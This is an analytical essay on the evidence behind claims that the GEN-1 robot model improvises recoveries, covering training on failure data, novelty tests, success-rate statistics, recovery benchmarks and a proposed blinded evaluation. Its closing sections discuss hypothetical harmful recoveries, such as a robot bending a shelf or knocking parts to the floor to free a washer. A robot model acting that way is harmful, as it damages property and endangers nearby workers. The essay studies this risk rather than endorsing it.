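Adding raw recordings of failures and recoveries to the training data can make a policy worse. In the towel-folding tests of *RePO-VLA* (2026), a policy trained only on successful runs folded the towel 40% of the time. After the researchers added raw recordings of failures and recoveries, it never succeeded. Cutting the recordings into sections and adding resets brought the success rate back to 40%. A larger set of such data gave 20%, but the same set gave 70% when training also used an estimate of how good each action was. Under deliberately difficult conditions, the policy trained only on successes folded the towel 20% of the time and the final policy 70%. All the rates are multiples of ten,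 which suggests about ten trials per setting, so small differences mean little, but the fall from 40% to zero and the rise to 70% are less likely to be due to chance.

This is a problem for the simplest version of Generalist's explanation, because the company's recordings contain slips as well as fixes. A policy that copies everything will copy the slips too, as the robots that learned to miss before grasping did. People usually finish what they are doing, so most slips in the half a million hours of recordings probably lead to a fix. At that scale, this may be enough for a policy to learn to recover, or later training may have to favour the fixes.

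#### Practice

Physical Intelligence developed a way to favour the fixes for π∗0.6. Its robots attempt a task, and a person marks each run as a success or a failure. A second network, the value function V, learns to predict how many steps remain until success, written as a negative number. The training procedure then computes an advantage for each action:

A = V(after N steps) − V(before) − N.

Suppose the robot has a bad grip and the value function predicts 200 more steps to finish the task. The robot regrasps, and 50 steps later the prediction is 120. The advantage is −120 + 200 − 50 = 30, so the regrasp saved an estimated 30 steps. The slip that caused the bad grip would have a negative advantage, even though it happened in the same run. Training keeps both actions but labels each as positive or negative, depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task. When the robot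 is working, the policy receives the positive label as an input and produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

Most of the company's results combine this practice with corrections from human operators, but Amin and colleagues ran two tests with practice alone. In one, robots folded T-shirts and shorts over two rounds of 300 runs. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and items folded per hour rose by half over both rounds. In the other, the researchers laid a shirt in a position from which the earlier policy often misfolded it, and counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centred and faced up. After two rounds of 600 runs, the policy succeeded 97% of the time without new demonstrations.

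Practice alone can therefore remove a particular failure. But Amin and colleagues measured success and speed, not recovery, and the robot may have learned to avoid the bad fold rather than to fix it. They also describe the robot's exploration as largely greedy, meaning that it mostly does what its policy already favours and finds new solutions through random variation or human intervention. If GEN-1 practises in a similar way, reinforcement learning could make an occasional two-handed turn of the washer dependable, but the robot would first have to make that turn without having practised it.

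## In what sense the motions were new

Taken literally, every movement a robot makes is new, because no two rollouts match to the millimetre. A claim of novelty therefore needs a measure of how different two movements are, and a limit beyond which they count as different. A movement m is new relative to a set of recordings D if

d(m, x) > δ for every stretch x of the recordings in D,

where d is the difference between two movements and δ is the limit. If δ is close to zero, everything is new. If δ is large, almost nothing is, since most handling of objects consists of reaching, gripping, turning, pushing and letting go.

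Descriptions of GEN-1's recoveries as "not explicitly taught" leave all of this open. The choice of recordings matters most, and "not explicitly taught" can mean at least three things:

- New to the task: the demonstrations for the task do not contain the movement.
- New to the model: the pretraining recordings do not contain it either.
- New in kind: the movement is not even a simple variation or combination of movements in the recordings.

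Other companies use equally loose wording. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) advertises a model that performs "tasks it was never shown", a phrase that would fit any of the three.

Even if a movement is missing from every earlier recording, GEN-1 could also have learned it through reinforcement learning before someone filmed it.

### Absent from the task's demonstrations

In the baggie case, which has the best evidence, the movement was new to the task. Barry told Automated that Andy Zeng watched every minute of data the team had collected for the task and found no right-handed pick-up.

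But that model already had a pretrained base, and Barry describes Zeng's search as covering only the data for the baggie task. People often pick things up with their right hands, so the pretraining recordings almost certainly contained right-handed pick-ups, though perhaps not of bags. The robot had learned the shake from the demonstrations. It only had to combine the shake with a right-handed pick-up, or mirror what it had learned to do with its left hand, and neither would make the result a new kind of movement.

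Generalist makes a similarly limited claim about its GEN-0 clips. It says that the robots do "just a little more" than one would expect from the post-training data, but does not compare their movements with the pretraining data.

Generalist made a stronger claim about GEN-1, writing that the recoveries with the washer and with large deformable objects were "well outside the training distribution", but it did not specify whether it meant the data for the task or all of the training data. If it meant the task data, the claim should be easy to check, because GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. One person could watch all of it, but Generalist has not reported that anyone did.

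Barry said the two-handed turn of the washer is not in the dataset, but that he can't prove it because there is now too much data for Zeng to watch it all. Barry seems to have meant the pretraining recordings. Watching half a million hours of recordings at eight hours a day would take about 170 years.

Hofer instead writes in Digitec that the faults, rather than the robot's responses to them, lie far outside the training data. A robot can respond to an unfamiliar fault with a familiar movement, for example by picking up a part that has slid somewhere unusual. An unfamiliar fault is therefore weaker evidence of novelty than an unfamiliar movement.

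### Absent from pretraining

The pretraining data probably includes movements like the two-handed turn, because the people who made the recordings used pincers much like the robot's. If they picked up a coin or a screw the wrong way round, they could correct it in much the same three ways as GEN-1 could with its washer.

Nobody outside the company knows how often people made such a turn. If they did it for one second in every hour, half a million hours would contain almost 140 hours of such turns, some of which may have involved washers.

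The toy stuck in the bag raises the same doubt. Forbes wrote that the robot's response would be muscle memory for a human worker. A movement that ordinary is likely to appear in a huge collection of recordings of people. Generalist had also been teaching robots to shake bags since the baggie task, and it hasn't said whether GEN-1 trained on data from that work.

Generalist's two main claims about these recoveries are that they come from pretraining and that they are well outside the training distribution. These claims are in tension, because the more examples of a recovery the pretraining data contain, the better pretraining explains it and the less new it is. The claims can both be true if "training distribution" refers only to the task data, or if the model learned something more general from pretraining than the movements in the recordings, though this second possibility needs evidence.

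### Searching 1,891,392 scenes

Generalist has described a search of its pretraining data for one case, involving the later model GEN-1.5. The team fine-tuned the model on five minutes of recordings of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. When the robot had a dustpan instead, it used the dustpan to lift the block and dump it into the bowl. Generalist then used a "nearest neighbor language search" over 1,891,392 scenes to look for the most similar activities in the pretraining data.

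The company does not explain the search further, but the usual method starts from a written description of each scene. A language model converts every description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. The program converts the query in the same way. The query might be "put a block in a bowl using a dustpan". If u is the list for a scene and v the list for the query, their similarity is

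s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The nearest neighbours are the scenes with the highest s.

This method compares words, but the question is about movements. A cook who pushes chopped onions onto a knife blade with one hand, then lifts the blade and tips them into a pan, moves much as the robot did with the dustpan. But the scene's description might read "cooking dinner", which has little in common with blocks, bowls or dustpans. Searching for "dustpan" would instead find people sweeping floors, who don't usually empty the dustpan into a bowl.

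Generalist reports that the nearest examples "bear little resemblance to the task". A language search could give that result even if the recordings contained thousands of similar movements.

Brief movements are especially easy to miss. If the scenes covered the half a million hours that Generalist had reported by April, they would average about 16 minutes each. A description of 16 minutes in a kitchen is unlikely to mention someone scooping up crumbs for two seconds. However, Generalist does not give the length of the scenes, and its descriptions may be more detailed.

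The search makes it less likely that the recordings contain the same task with the same tool. Generalist concludes that, "to the best of our knowledge", the pretraining data contain no dustpan used this way.

Searching by movement would be better. The recordings include the path of each hand, so a program could compare those paths with the robot's and rank the scenes by how closely they match. It would have to ignore some differences, such as the angle of a scoop or which hand makes it, to avoid counting the same movement as a different one.

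Researchers could run an even stronger test by deleting every scene in which someone scoops something up and tips it out from the training data, retraining the model and giving the robot the dustpan. If the robot still used the dustpan to lift the block, it could not be copying the motion from those scenes. Repeating more than eight months of pretraining for one test is hardly practical, but a smaller model might be enough.

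### What "connects ideas" could mean

According to some descriptions, GEN-1 has more than a large stock of movements and "connects ideas" to solve new problems. That phrase does not appear in Generalist's announcement, but a similar claim appears in *Inside The $440 Million Startup Building The Brain For Physical AI*, a video profile of the company. In it, an unnamed speaker from Generalist says that a GEN-1 robot servicing a robot vacuum cleaner is "drawing on all of its experience from all of its pre-training" to judge how hard to pull off the cleaning pads and how to flip the vacuum over with two hands.

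A model can draw on experience in several ways. The least demanding is interpolation, which means filling in between examples. Suppose one demonstration shows a washer 10 centimetres from the robot and another shows one 20 centimetres away. For a washer at 15 centimetres, a reach halfway between the two will do:

a = (1 − λ)a₁ + λa₂, with λ = 0.5,

where a₁ and a₂ are the two demonstrated reaches. A real network blends examples in more complicated ways, but the result still lies within the range of what the demonstrators did.

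A model combines skills when it uses separately learned abilities together in a way that no training example shows. Researchers call this compositional generalization. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the announcement of a rival robot model, illustrates it with language models. A model that can translate English into French and write in the data format JSON can produce a French translation in JSON. For a robot, the two abilities might be holding an object still with one hand, learned while opening jars, and turning an object with the other, learned while sorting screws.

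A system that reasons about means and ends compares the present state with the goal, predicts what various actions would do and chooses one because of its predicted result. It can take a step that is useless in itself, such as clearing a path, because the step makes a later one possible. Combining skills does not require such prediction, since the model may have learned only that one movement tends to follow another.

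Generalist quotes the psychologist William James, who described intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means. The three washer recoveries fit that description, but so would those of a policy that had learned a separate response to each of three bad grips and neither predicted anything nor compared the responses. So James's criterion can't show whether GEN-1 reasons about its goal.

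### Two demonstrations, one continuous task

GEN-1.5 offers clearer examples of combination than anything Generalist has published about GEN-1, though they are only indirect evidence about the earlier model.

The most useful examples depend on how GEN-1.5 learns a task from a single demonstration. The model takes in the last 30 seconds of video and other sensor data at once. A member of the team fills part of that window with a recording of someone doing the task, which Generalist calls a physical prompt, and the robot's current observations fill the rest. The policy becomes a = π(o, p), where p is the prompt, and its parameters do not change.

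Generalist tested this on ten short tasks, including opening zippers and jars and taking money out of a wallet. The demonstrations lasted 3 to 12 seconds, and the robot succeeded 59% of the time on average. Ten steps of fine-tuning on five minutes of demonstrations per task raised the rate to 83%.

The team did not deliberately put these tasks into the pretraining data, but it also chose them without regard to what the data already contained, so the model may have been trained on many similar tasks. Generalist compares this kind of learning to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". A few seconds of video can indicate which of its existing skills the model should use, but can't teach it how hard to grip a zipper.

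Generalist then put two demonstrations into the window together, one of someone unzipping a pencil pouch and one of someone taking money out of it. The team had recorded them separately, with nothing in between. The robot did both tasks in one go and supplied the connecting movements itself. It moved its hands to new positions, took new grips and recovered from errors, and it switched hands in ways that neither demonstration showed.

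This is good evidence that the model can combine two demonstrations. The recordings are short enough for anyone to check what they contain, unlike half a million hours of recordings. The connecting movements are clearly new to the task, but they are among the most common in any manual work, so they are very unlikely to be new to the model.

The order of the two tasks is ordinary as well. People who unzip a pouch usually take something out of it next, and the model may have learned that sequence in pretraining. Chaining two tasks that people rarely do in a row, such as unzipping a pouch and then unscrewing a jar, would better test whether the model can combine tasks without relying on a familiar sequence. Generalist gives no success rate for chained prompts.

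### Bananas, dustpans and jar lids

The robot had learned to sweep with a brush, and it also managed to sweep with a banana, though this required little that was new. *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes the robot laying the banana crosswise on the table and sweeping the block into the bowl bit by bit. This is the demonstrated movement with a different object in the gripper. The robot still had to find a workable grip on the banana and treat it as a tool for pushing rather than an object to put in the bowl.

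With the dustpan, the robot had to depart further from the five minutes of demonstrations, which never showed anyone lifting the block. In the run that 华尔街见闻 describes, the robot used its other hand to push the block onto the dustpan, then lifted the dustpan and emptied it into the bowl. Generalist writes that the robot did this in a variety of ways across its runs.

The dustpan is the strongest of Generalist's examples of combining movements, because the robot reached the same result through a different sequence of contacts. The individual movements of pushing, lifting and tipping are familiar. Generalist calls the contact sequence "entirely new", and the order of the movements may be new, but the search by description can't establish that.

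Pretraining with many tools may have made such substitutions easier. Videos from Generalist show robots using tongs and a whisk as hands. If GEN-1.5's data covered as many tools as GEN-1's, the model had trained on many examples of moving one object with another, and using a banana as a tool would be similar.

Turning a jar lid with two hands is a weaker example. The demonstrations used one hand, but the robot sometimes used both, which Generalist calls a fundamentally different strategy. As with the baggie, though, the movement was a familiar one that the demonstrations happened not to include. Many people open jars with two hands, and Generalist compares the movement only with the data for the task.

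### Recall, recombination or planning

Three explanations are in play for all these cases. Under recall, the model has seen people do something very similar and does it again, with small adjustments. Under recombination, it puts together parts that it learned in different places. Under planning, it predicts what its actions would lead to and picks one that serves the goal. They make different predictions:

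| Explanation | After training without similar recordings | With familiar parts in an unfamiliar arrangement | When the usual response would do damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | The behaviour disappears | The robot mostly fails | The robot makes the usual response |
| Recombination | The behaviour survives unless one of its parts is missing too | The robot often succeeds | The robot makes the usual response unless the recordings show people avoiding it |
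| Planning | The behaviour survives or gives way to another that works | The robot succeeds, even over several steps | The robot chooses something else |

The last column suggests a fairly easy experiment with the bag. The snagged object could be a flimsy model that falls apart when shaken, of a kind the robot had not handled before. A robot that had only learned to shake a bag when something gets stuck would shake it, while one that predicted the result would try something else, provided it could tell by looking that shaking would break the object. Neither Forbes nor Generalist describes such a test.

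There is some evidence for recall. The robots that learned to miss an object before grasping it copied their demonstrators so closely that they reproduced an action that did nothing for the task. In a GEN-1.5 test, the team fine-tuned the model for a single step on putting a block into a bowl, then covered the bowl with a sheet of paper. The robot removed the paper, put the block in the bowl, and sometimes laid the paper back on top.

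A planner would remove the paper but have no reason to put it back, since the block was already in the bowl. People often put lids and covers back, so a model that continues familiar sequences of human movement might well do the same. Although the removal alone looks like reasoning about means and ends, the whole sequence looks more like habit.

Generalist also reports that ten steps of fine-tuning change GEN-1.5's parameters by less than 0.15%, and suggests that the fine-tuning "slightly reconfigures knowledge already present". This finding fits recall and recombination equally well, and it does not rule out planning, because a model could have learned to plan during pretraining.

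The evidence that GEN-1 plans comes mostly from descriptions. According to SiliconANGLE, Generalist's researchers say that GEN-1 plans and works around its training. 华尔街见闻 writes that the robot with the dustpan reasoned out the solution by itself. Both outlets were describing behaviour, and a viewer can't tell from a short video whether the model predicted the result. A researcher with access to the network could look for such a prediction in its internal activity before the arm moves, but Generalist has published nothing of this kind.

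Some other systems include prediction as a visible part of their design. In the Kempner Institute's *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination*, the researcher Yilun Du describes robots that generate video to anticipate a chain of consequences, not only the next move. Anyone can compare the generated video with what happens next.

Recall with small adjustments is enough to explain GEN-1's two-handed turn of the washer, since people holding pincers must often have turned small objects that way. Recombination or planning could also explain it, but this one event does not require planning.

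### What other laboratories have found

Robots can combine skills because their designers built them to. TechRadar's *A robot just learned 1,000 tasks in a single day* reports on a robot arm that learned each task from one demonstration. The system splits an action into simpler phases and reuses what it learned from earlier tasks. The researchers chose the phases, so the reuse was a planned part of the method.

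New behaviour can also come from artificial training data. *DreamGen*, an episode of the podcast robopapers, covers a method that adapts a video generator to a particular robot. The generator produces realistic clips of the robot doing familiar and unfamiliar tasks, and a policy then trains on them. The policy may therefore learn behaviour that appears in the generated clips but in no real recording. Generalist has not reported training GEN-1 on generated video, so the washer recovery probably did not come from this method.

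Combinations that nobody designed are harder to demonstrate. Physical Intelligence reported what it called the first signs of them two weeks after GEN-1 came out. A year earlier, in *π0.5* (2025), the company had called generalization the biggest challenge in robotics and written that it must occur at many levels. With π0.7, it tested two of those levels separately, the robot's body and the task.

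The first test was to fold laundry with a robot that had no laundry data. Physical Intelligence had recorded people folding laundry with a smaller two-armed robot. It then ran the model on a pair of heavy industrial arms, which had to move in a substantially different way. The robot folded consistently, and its success rate matched that of expert operators who had collected the original data and were trying the larger arms for the first time. Those operators had an average of 375 hours of experience controlling robots remotely.

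The comparison with the operators gives the success rate a human reference point, which Generalist's examples lack. The model combined knowledge of the task learned on one body with control of another. GEN-1 has to do something similar whenever it transfers a movement from human hands to a robot, though it first gets an hour of data from the new robot.

In the second test, the team asked a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which they had collected no demonstrations. The robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the task step by step. After several such sessions, the team used the instructions to fine-tune a second model, which breaks the task into steps and passes them to the first. The robot could then do the task without a coach.

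The company also searched its training data for examples of the task, which the robot had supposedly never seen, and found more than it expected. It found two episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer in someone's home, and some related data from the public DROID collection. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can figure out tasks* reports only two relevant episodes in total, and describes the one from the public collection as a robot placing a plastic bottle inside an air fryer. By either count, the data contained only parts of the task.

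That makes recombination the best explanation for the air fryer, though the search has the same weakness as Generalist's. The model also learned from web images and text, and Physical Intelligence thinks some of the knowledge came from them. Lucy Shi, one of its researchers, told the reporter that it is "very hard to track down where the knowledge is coming from".

The coaching suggests that π0.7 could carry out most of the steps, including some it had never done in that setting, but couldn't work out the whole sequence alone. The person supplied the order of the steps, which reasoning about means and ends would otherwise have provided.

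GEN-1 has to select a recovery by itself during a rollout. But turning a washer or shaking a bag takes only one or two steps, and the bad grip or snagged toy is in plain view of the cameras. Selecting a familiar response to a visible problem is much easier than working out a long sequence of steps for an unfamiliar machine. Researchers have begun to build tests for such differences. *MESA* (2026), for instance, is a framework for evaluating how robots generalize to new combinations, meanings and spatial arrangements. To learn whether GEN-1 can work out a long, unfamiliar sequence, someone would need to give it mishaps that take several steps to fix, in an order people rarely use.

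## How strong the evidence is

The evidence that GEN-1 is reliable is much better than the evidence that it improvises. Generalist has published how often GEN-1 finishes some of its tasks, how long it keeps going without help and how fast it works, but not how often it recovers after something goes wrong.

### Success rates

Generalist compared GEN-1 on three tasks with GEN-0 as it stood in November 2025, and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining.

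| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The company advertises the averages in the last row. They match the means of these three tasks, so they appear to leave out the shirts, blocks and car parts.

Generalist doesn't give the number of trials. If 99% is an ordinary rounded percentage, each task had at least 67 trials, because one failure in 66 would round to 98%. If the robot succeeded in 99 of 100 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 95% to just under 100%. That range hardly affects the comparison between models, since luck can't explain a gap of 97 points on the vacuums. It matters more to a factory, where a 95% success rate means 50 failures in every thousand boxes.

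Comparing GEN-1 with the November version also makes GEN-1's lead look larger. Generalist notes that it had since shown an improved model, pretrained with GEN-0, on a task similar to phone packing. The lead over the best earlier system is therefore probably smaller than 37 points, but Generalist gives no success rate for the improved model, so nobody outside the company can say how much smaller.

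### Unbroken runs

GEN-1 also folded 86 T-shirts, packed more than 100 phones, folded more than 200 boxes, serviced more than 200 vacuums and packed more than 1,800 blocks, doing each task that many times in a row without a person stepping in. It sorted car parts for over an hour, also without help, though Generalist doesn't say how many kits it completed.

Suppose for now that every item in these runs was a success. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that the run leaves plausible, called the 95% upper bound:

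p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact requirements as 29 clean trials for a bound of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

| Run | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of such a run at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 86 shirts | 3.4% | 42% |
| 100 phones | 3.0% | 37% |
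| 200 boxes or vacuums | 1.5% | 13% |
| 1,800 blocks | 0.17% | 1 in 72 million |

A robot that fails on one shirt in 30 could have produced the shirt run. The box run is consistent with a 99% success rate but is too short to establish it. GEN-1 packed 1,800 blocks in a row, and a robot needs a success rate of about 99.96% to have an even chance of doing that. Its success rate with blocks must therefore be well above 99%, though this is also one of the simplest tasks.

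These bounds assume that someone fixed the length of the run in advance. A company could instead film for days and publish the longest run. At a success rate of s, the average number of trials before the first run of n successes is

(1 − sⁿ) / ((1 − s)sⁿ).

A robot that succeeds 99% of the time would need to fold about 650 boxes, on average, to get 200 successes in a row. At 98%, it would need about 2,800. Folding that many takes a little over nine hours at GEN-1's speed, so a 98% robot could produce the box video within a couple of working days. Choosing the best run can't explain the block result in the same way, because a 99% robot would need about seven billion blocks to achieve it. Generalist has not said how it chose any of the runs.

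*R-BED* adds that the trials must be run in the conditions where the system will operate. Folding two hundred identical boxes on one table tests a narrow range of conditions, and more repetitions would not widen it.

### Speed

GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds, 2.8 times as fast as GEN-0 and π0 (an early Physical Intelligence model), which each took about 34 seconds on identical boxes. Generalist timed the robot from when it touched the box to fold it until the fold was complete, so the timing excludes fetching the box and putting it away. GEN-1 packs a phone in 15.5 seconds, also 2.8 times as fast as GEN-0, which implies that GEN-0 took about 43 seconds.

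Generalist says GEN-1 can work faster than the people in its demonstrations, but doesn't give their times, which would be useful for comparison. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) tested four publicly available models on a real arm that moved objects between bins. The best model took about seven times as long per item as a person steering the same arm.

A fold that includes a fumble and a second attempt takes longer than a clean one, but a single average also hides this difference. Arkhangelskiy recommends publishing the whole distribution of completion times, with permanent failures counted as runs that never finish. If Generalist released the times of all 200 folds, readers could look for recoveries among the slow ones.

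### Recoveries hidden in the totals

"Without intervention" means that nobody helped or reset the robot, but the robot may still have made mistakes. A robot that fumbled 30 of its 200 boxes and recovered every time would have the same unbroken run as one that never fumbled. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) similarly notes that a 90% success rate with retries is not equivalent to 90% on the first attempt. The runs behind GEN-1's reliability figures may therefore include hundreds of recoveries or almost none.

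They may also contain mistakes that the robot never fixed. A robot can leave a sleeve sticking out and move on to the next shirt, and Generalist does not define a successful fold. In Arkhangelskiy's test, the operator stopped the model ACT in only 2.0% of its runs, the lowest rate of the four models. But ACT averaged about 101 seconds per item, compared with about 77 for the two leading models, which the operator stopped twice as often. Objects that a robot dropped outside the work area did not count as stops.

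The long videos don't help much with counting recoveries. Generalist shows the shirts, blocks, vacuums and car parts at 50 times normal speed, so a two-second regrasp lasts about one frame.

The public evidence establishes that some recoveries happened, but it isn't enough to calculate how often the robot recovers when something goes wrong. It consists of a handful of clips, the company's descriptions and employees' recollections. A recovery rate would require a count of every time something went wrong. For the washer, that means every time a blow left it crooked, including the times the robot then dropped it. Without that count, readers can't tell whether the robot rescues nine washers in ten or rescued only the one on camera.

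Other researchers report such clips more carefully. *ARSTAG* (2026), a paper on generating robot training data, shows a robot regrasping bricks and screws after an operator moves them. The paper labels these recordings as selected examples and reports its success rate separately, showing the outcome of all 40 trials, including the failures.

### What outsiders make of the claims

*This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2*, a newsletter published soon after the announcement, accepted box folding as a new record because other models had attempted the same task, but found the remaining comparisons less direct. It judged Physical Intelligence's folding of varied clothes in an unfamiliar home to be probably more impressive than GEN-1's folding of 86 T-shirts in a row. It also praised the range of simple, dexterous tasks that GEN-1 performs, and reported seeing no such range from any other model.

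Generalist did not report every task it attempted. The company admits that some fell short of 99%, and that some would need even higher rates or speeds to be useful. The newsletter's sharpest question is whether nearly all the tasks reached 99%, or half, or a fifth. If a company tries 30 tasks and reports only the six best, each figure can be accurate and still mislead a customer about how the model would do on other tasks.

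No outside laboratory has published a replication, and few could attempt one because GEN-1 is open only to early-access partners. A live demonstration best answers the suspicion of selective filming, because the audience also sees the failures. Generalist's *The Real Breakthrough Behind Our GTC Demo* describes a robot that packed boxes during every open hour of the Nvidia conference in March 2026. The robot had been in the company's offices for only a few days, and the team used no data from the exhibition hall. They hit things with the hockey stick there too. The exhibition hall was a harder setting than a laboratory, but the robot ran GEN-0 rather than GEN-1. The company also published no count of boxes, blows or failures, so even this demonstration gives no failure rate.

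Generalist has also published modest numbers, so it is not simply hiding its weaker results. It reports that GEN-1.5 averages 59% from one demonstration and 83% after ten steps of fine-tuning, with standard deviations of 10 and 9 points. It also reports 66.5% on a task held out from training, after a single step on one minute of data. Ted Xiao, who worked on Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, considers the one-demonstration result the best so far of its kind, according to the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark. His praise is for how quickly GEN-1.5 learns a task. On improvisation, Generalist writes only that it is "more frequent" in GEN-1.5 than in GEN-1, without a figure for either.

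### How other models cope with disturbances

Several groups have measured how other robot models perform when conditions change. Most started from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many models succeed more than 90% of the time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are almost identical to its training tasks. When they moved the objects, success often fell to zero because the arms kept reaching for the old positions. One model made the motions of grasping a bottle of salad dressing that was no longer there.

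Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, varied seven conditions, one at a time. Changing the background did little harm to the better models, but changing the camera angle or the arm's starting position did a great deal. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a newer model, ABot-M0, holds up much better on the same variations. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, ran seven models 93,800 times in all, with and without 22 kinds of disturbance. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most damage, cutting the models' success rate to about a third of its usual level on average.

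These tests mainly measure robustness, because most of the changes are in place when the run begins. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery more directly. It took runs that had gone wrong, replayed the movements in simulation up to the mistake, and let a model take over from there.

| Test | Model | What changed | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | π0.5 | Object positions, in one group of tasks | Over 90% | 38% |
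| Zhou and colleagues | π0 and OpenVLA | The same | Over 90% | 0% |
| Fei and colleagues | π0 | Arm's starting position | 94.2% | 6.6% |
| *RoboSeed* | ABot-M0 | Arm's starting position | 96.75% | 60.77% |
| Chen and colleagues | Seven models | 22 disturbances | 79–97% | 40–63% |
| Li and colleagues | UnifoLM | Start from a mistake | 98.83% | 48.00% |
| Li and colleagues | π0.5 | Start from a mistake | 94.17% | 64.40% |

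The last two rows matter most for GEN-1. UnifoLM had the higher success rate under normal conditions but the lower one after a mistake, so a high success rate doesn't reliably predict how well a model recovers. The recovery rates are somewhat artificial, because Li and colleagues kept only situations of medium difficulty, from which four reference models had succeeded in 2 to 18 of 20 attempts.

The researchers also found, in a second simulator, that models were especially bad at recovering from their own mistakes. A model recovered from these 15% to 20% of the time, while other models given the same situations recovered 58% to 70% of the time. Part of this gap is expected, because the situations came from runs that the first model had failed. Still, it suggests a weakness in the hockey-stick evidence, which shows recovery from problems created by a person, because a model's own errors tend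 to lead to the situations it handles worst.

Recovery rates also depend on how hard the failure is to fix. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 2,178 failures into levels by what it takes to fix them. On one group of tasks, π0 recovered 56.4% of the time when it only had to retry, 41.9% when it had to adapt its movement, 24.6% when it first had to put an object right, and 8.4% when something outside the task was in the way. On the group with the longest tasks, none of the six models ever recovered at the hardest level. A washer that sits crooked in the gripper probably belongs to the second level, and a shirt in a heap to the third.

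Liu and colleagues also found that models recovered less often when they moved for longer between looks at the scene, which supports Generalist's emphasis on fast reactions.

The tests above don't show that GEN-1 is fragile, because they ran in simulation, on models that had far less recorded human handling to learn from, if any. Newer systems also do better. *Recova* averaged 78.8% over six LIBERO-PRO settings, though it used separate recovery programs that take over when the learned policy stalls. GEN-1 also has undisclosed components, so even an excellent recovery rate wouldn't show whether the trained network was responsible.

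### A test that would settle the claim

An independent laboratory could test this with existing equipment. It would first write a fixed list of disruptions and keep it from Generalist until training was over. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) provides a small example of such a list, with a definition of success for each of its four disruptions. These include moving a roll of tape while the arm is reaching for it and shifting a bowl after the robot has put a doll inside. For GEN-1, the list might include a washer knocked crooked, a slot that already holds a part, a toy caught on the rim of a bag and a shirt turned inside out. A mechanical pusher would deliver the knocks so that every model was tested with the same knock at the same point in the task.

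The laboratory would then compare four versions of GEN-1: one with both pretraining and reinforcement learning, one with only pretraining, one with only reinforcement learning, and one with neither. All four would get the same hour of robot data and the same surrounding software. Generalist's explanation would hold up if pretraining led to far more recoveries even without reinforcement learning, but not if reinforcement learning alone led to as many.

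A model without pretraining may fail before the disruption occurs, as GEN-0 did on 98% of the vacuums. To avoid this, every run should begin just after the disruption, with the washer already crooked in the gripper, much as the simulated runs in *RoboRecover* begin from a mistake.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. If one version recovers 80% of the time and another 50%, about 40 runs each will usually reveal the difference. For 80% against 70%, it takes about 290 each, or some 1,160 for all four versions. Arkhangelskiy found that 10 to 20 runs per condition is typical in the field, but a test this large is feasible. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) compared pretrained models with models trained from scratch in 1,800 blind runs on real robots. Pretraining helped, especially when conditions differed from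 those in training. This is encouraging for Generalist's argument, although the study used demonstration data from a different source and did not isolate recoveries.

A computer would pick the model for each run without telling the operator, as in *PhAIL*, and the scorers would work from video without knowing which model was used. Before scoring began, someone would watch the hour of robot data and list every recovery in it, so that the scorers could mark which of the robot's solutions were absent from the task's demonstrations. Checking whether those solutions were also absent from the pretraining data would require a separate search for similar movements.

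The scorers would record harmful recoveries separately from failed ones. A robot that gives up on a crooked washer takes up a few seconds of somebody's time, but one that bends the shelf to free the washer, or knocks three finished parts onto the floor while reaching for it, has done damage even if the washer ends up in its slot. An average can hide this damage. A version that recovers in 85% of runs but does damage in one run out of ten may be worse to own than a version that recovers in 70% and does none. Rare harm also takes many runs to rule out. By the same arithmetic as for the unbroken runs, the laboratory would need 299 disrupted runs without damage to put the rate below 1%.

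## Whether unprogrammed behaviour is an alignment question

Someone has to define harm before anyone can count harmful recoveries. The customer and the person working at the next bench both have views on what counts as harm, but a success rate reflects those views only if someone includes them in the definition of success. Alignment is the wider problem of making a system do what its users and others affected want, and avoid what they don't want.

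### What Generalist and the press said

Generalist itself raised this question in a short passage of the April announcement headed "Rethinking Alignment for Embodied Intelligence". The company points out that improvised movements are "physical actions with real consequences". It argues that success in robotics has no universal definition, because it depends on the task and workflow, and the user ultimately defines it. What the robot should not do may matter more than what it must do. Untaught behaviour can therefore be a strength, as when it rescues a run, but "also at times a liability". Generalist aims to improve its alignment methods and steer its models towards the behaviour users want.

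That is candid for a product announcement, but Generalist gives no example of a liability. The behaviours it names in the passage, such as reorganizing misplaced items, all sound useful. Generalist also mentions only users, not people who work near the robot without having chosen it.

Hofer writes in Digitec's magazine that GEN-1 masters movements it has not explicitly learnt. He treats this purely as an advantage over rigid programming and does not ask whether it is an alignment question.

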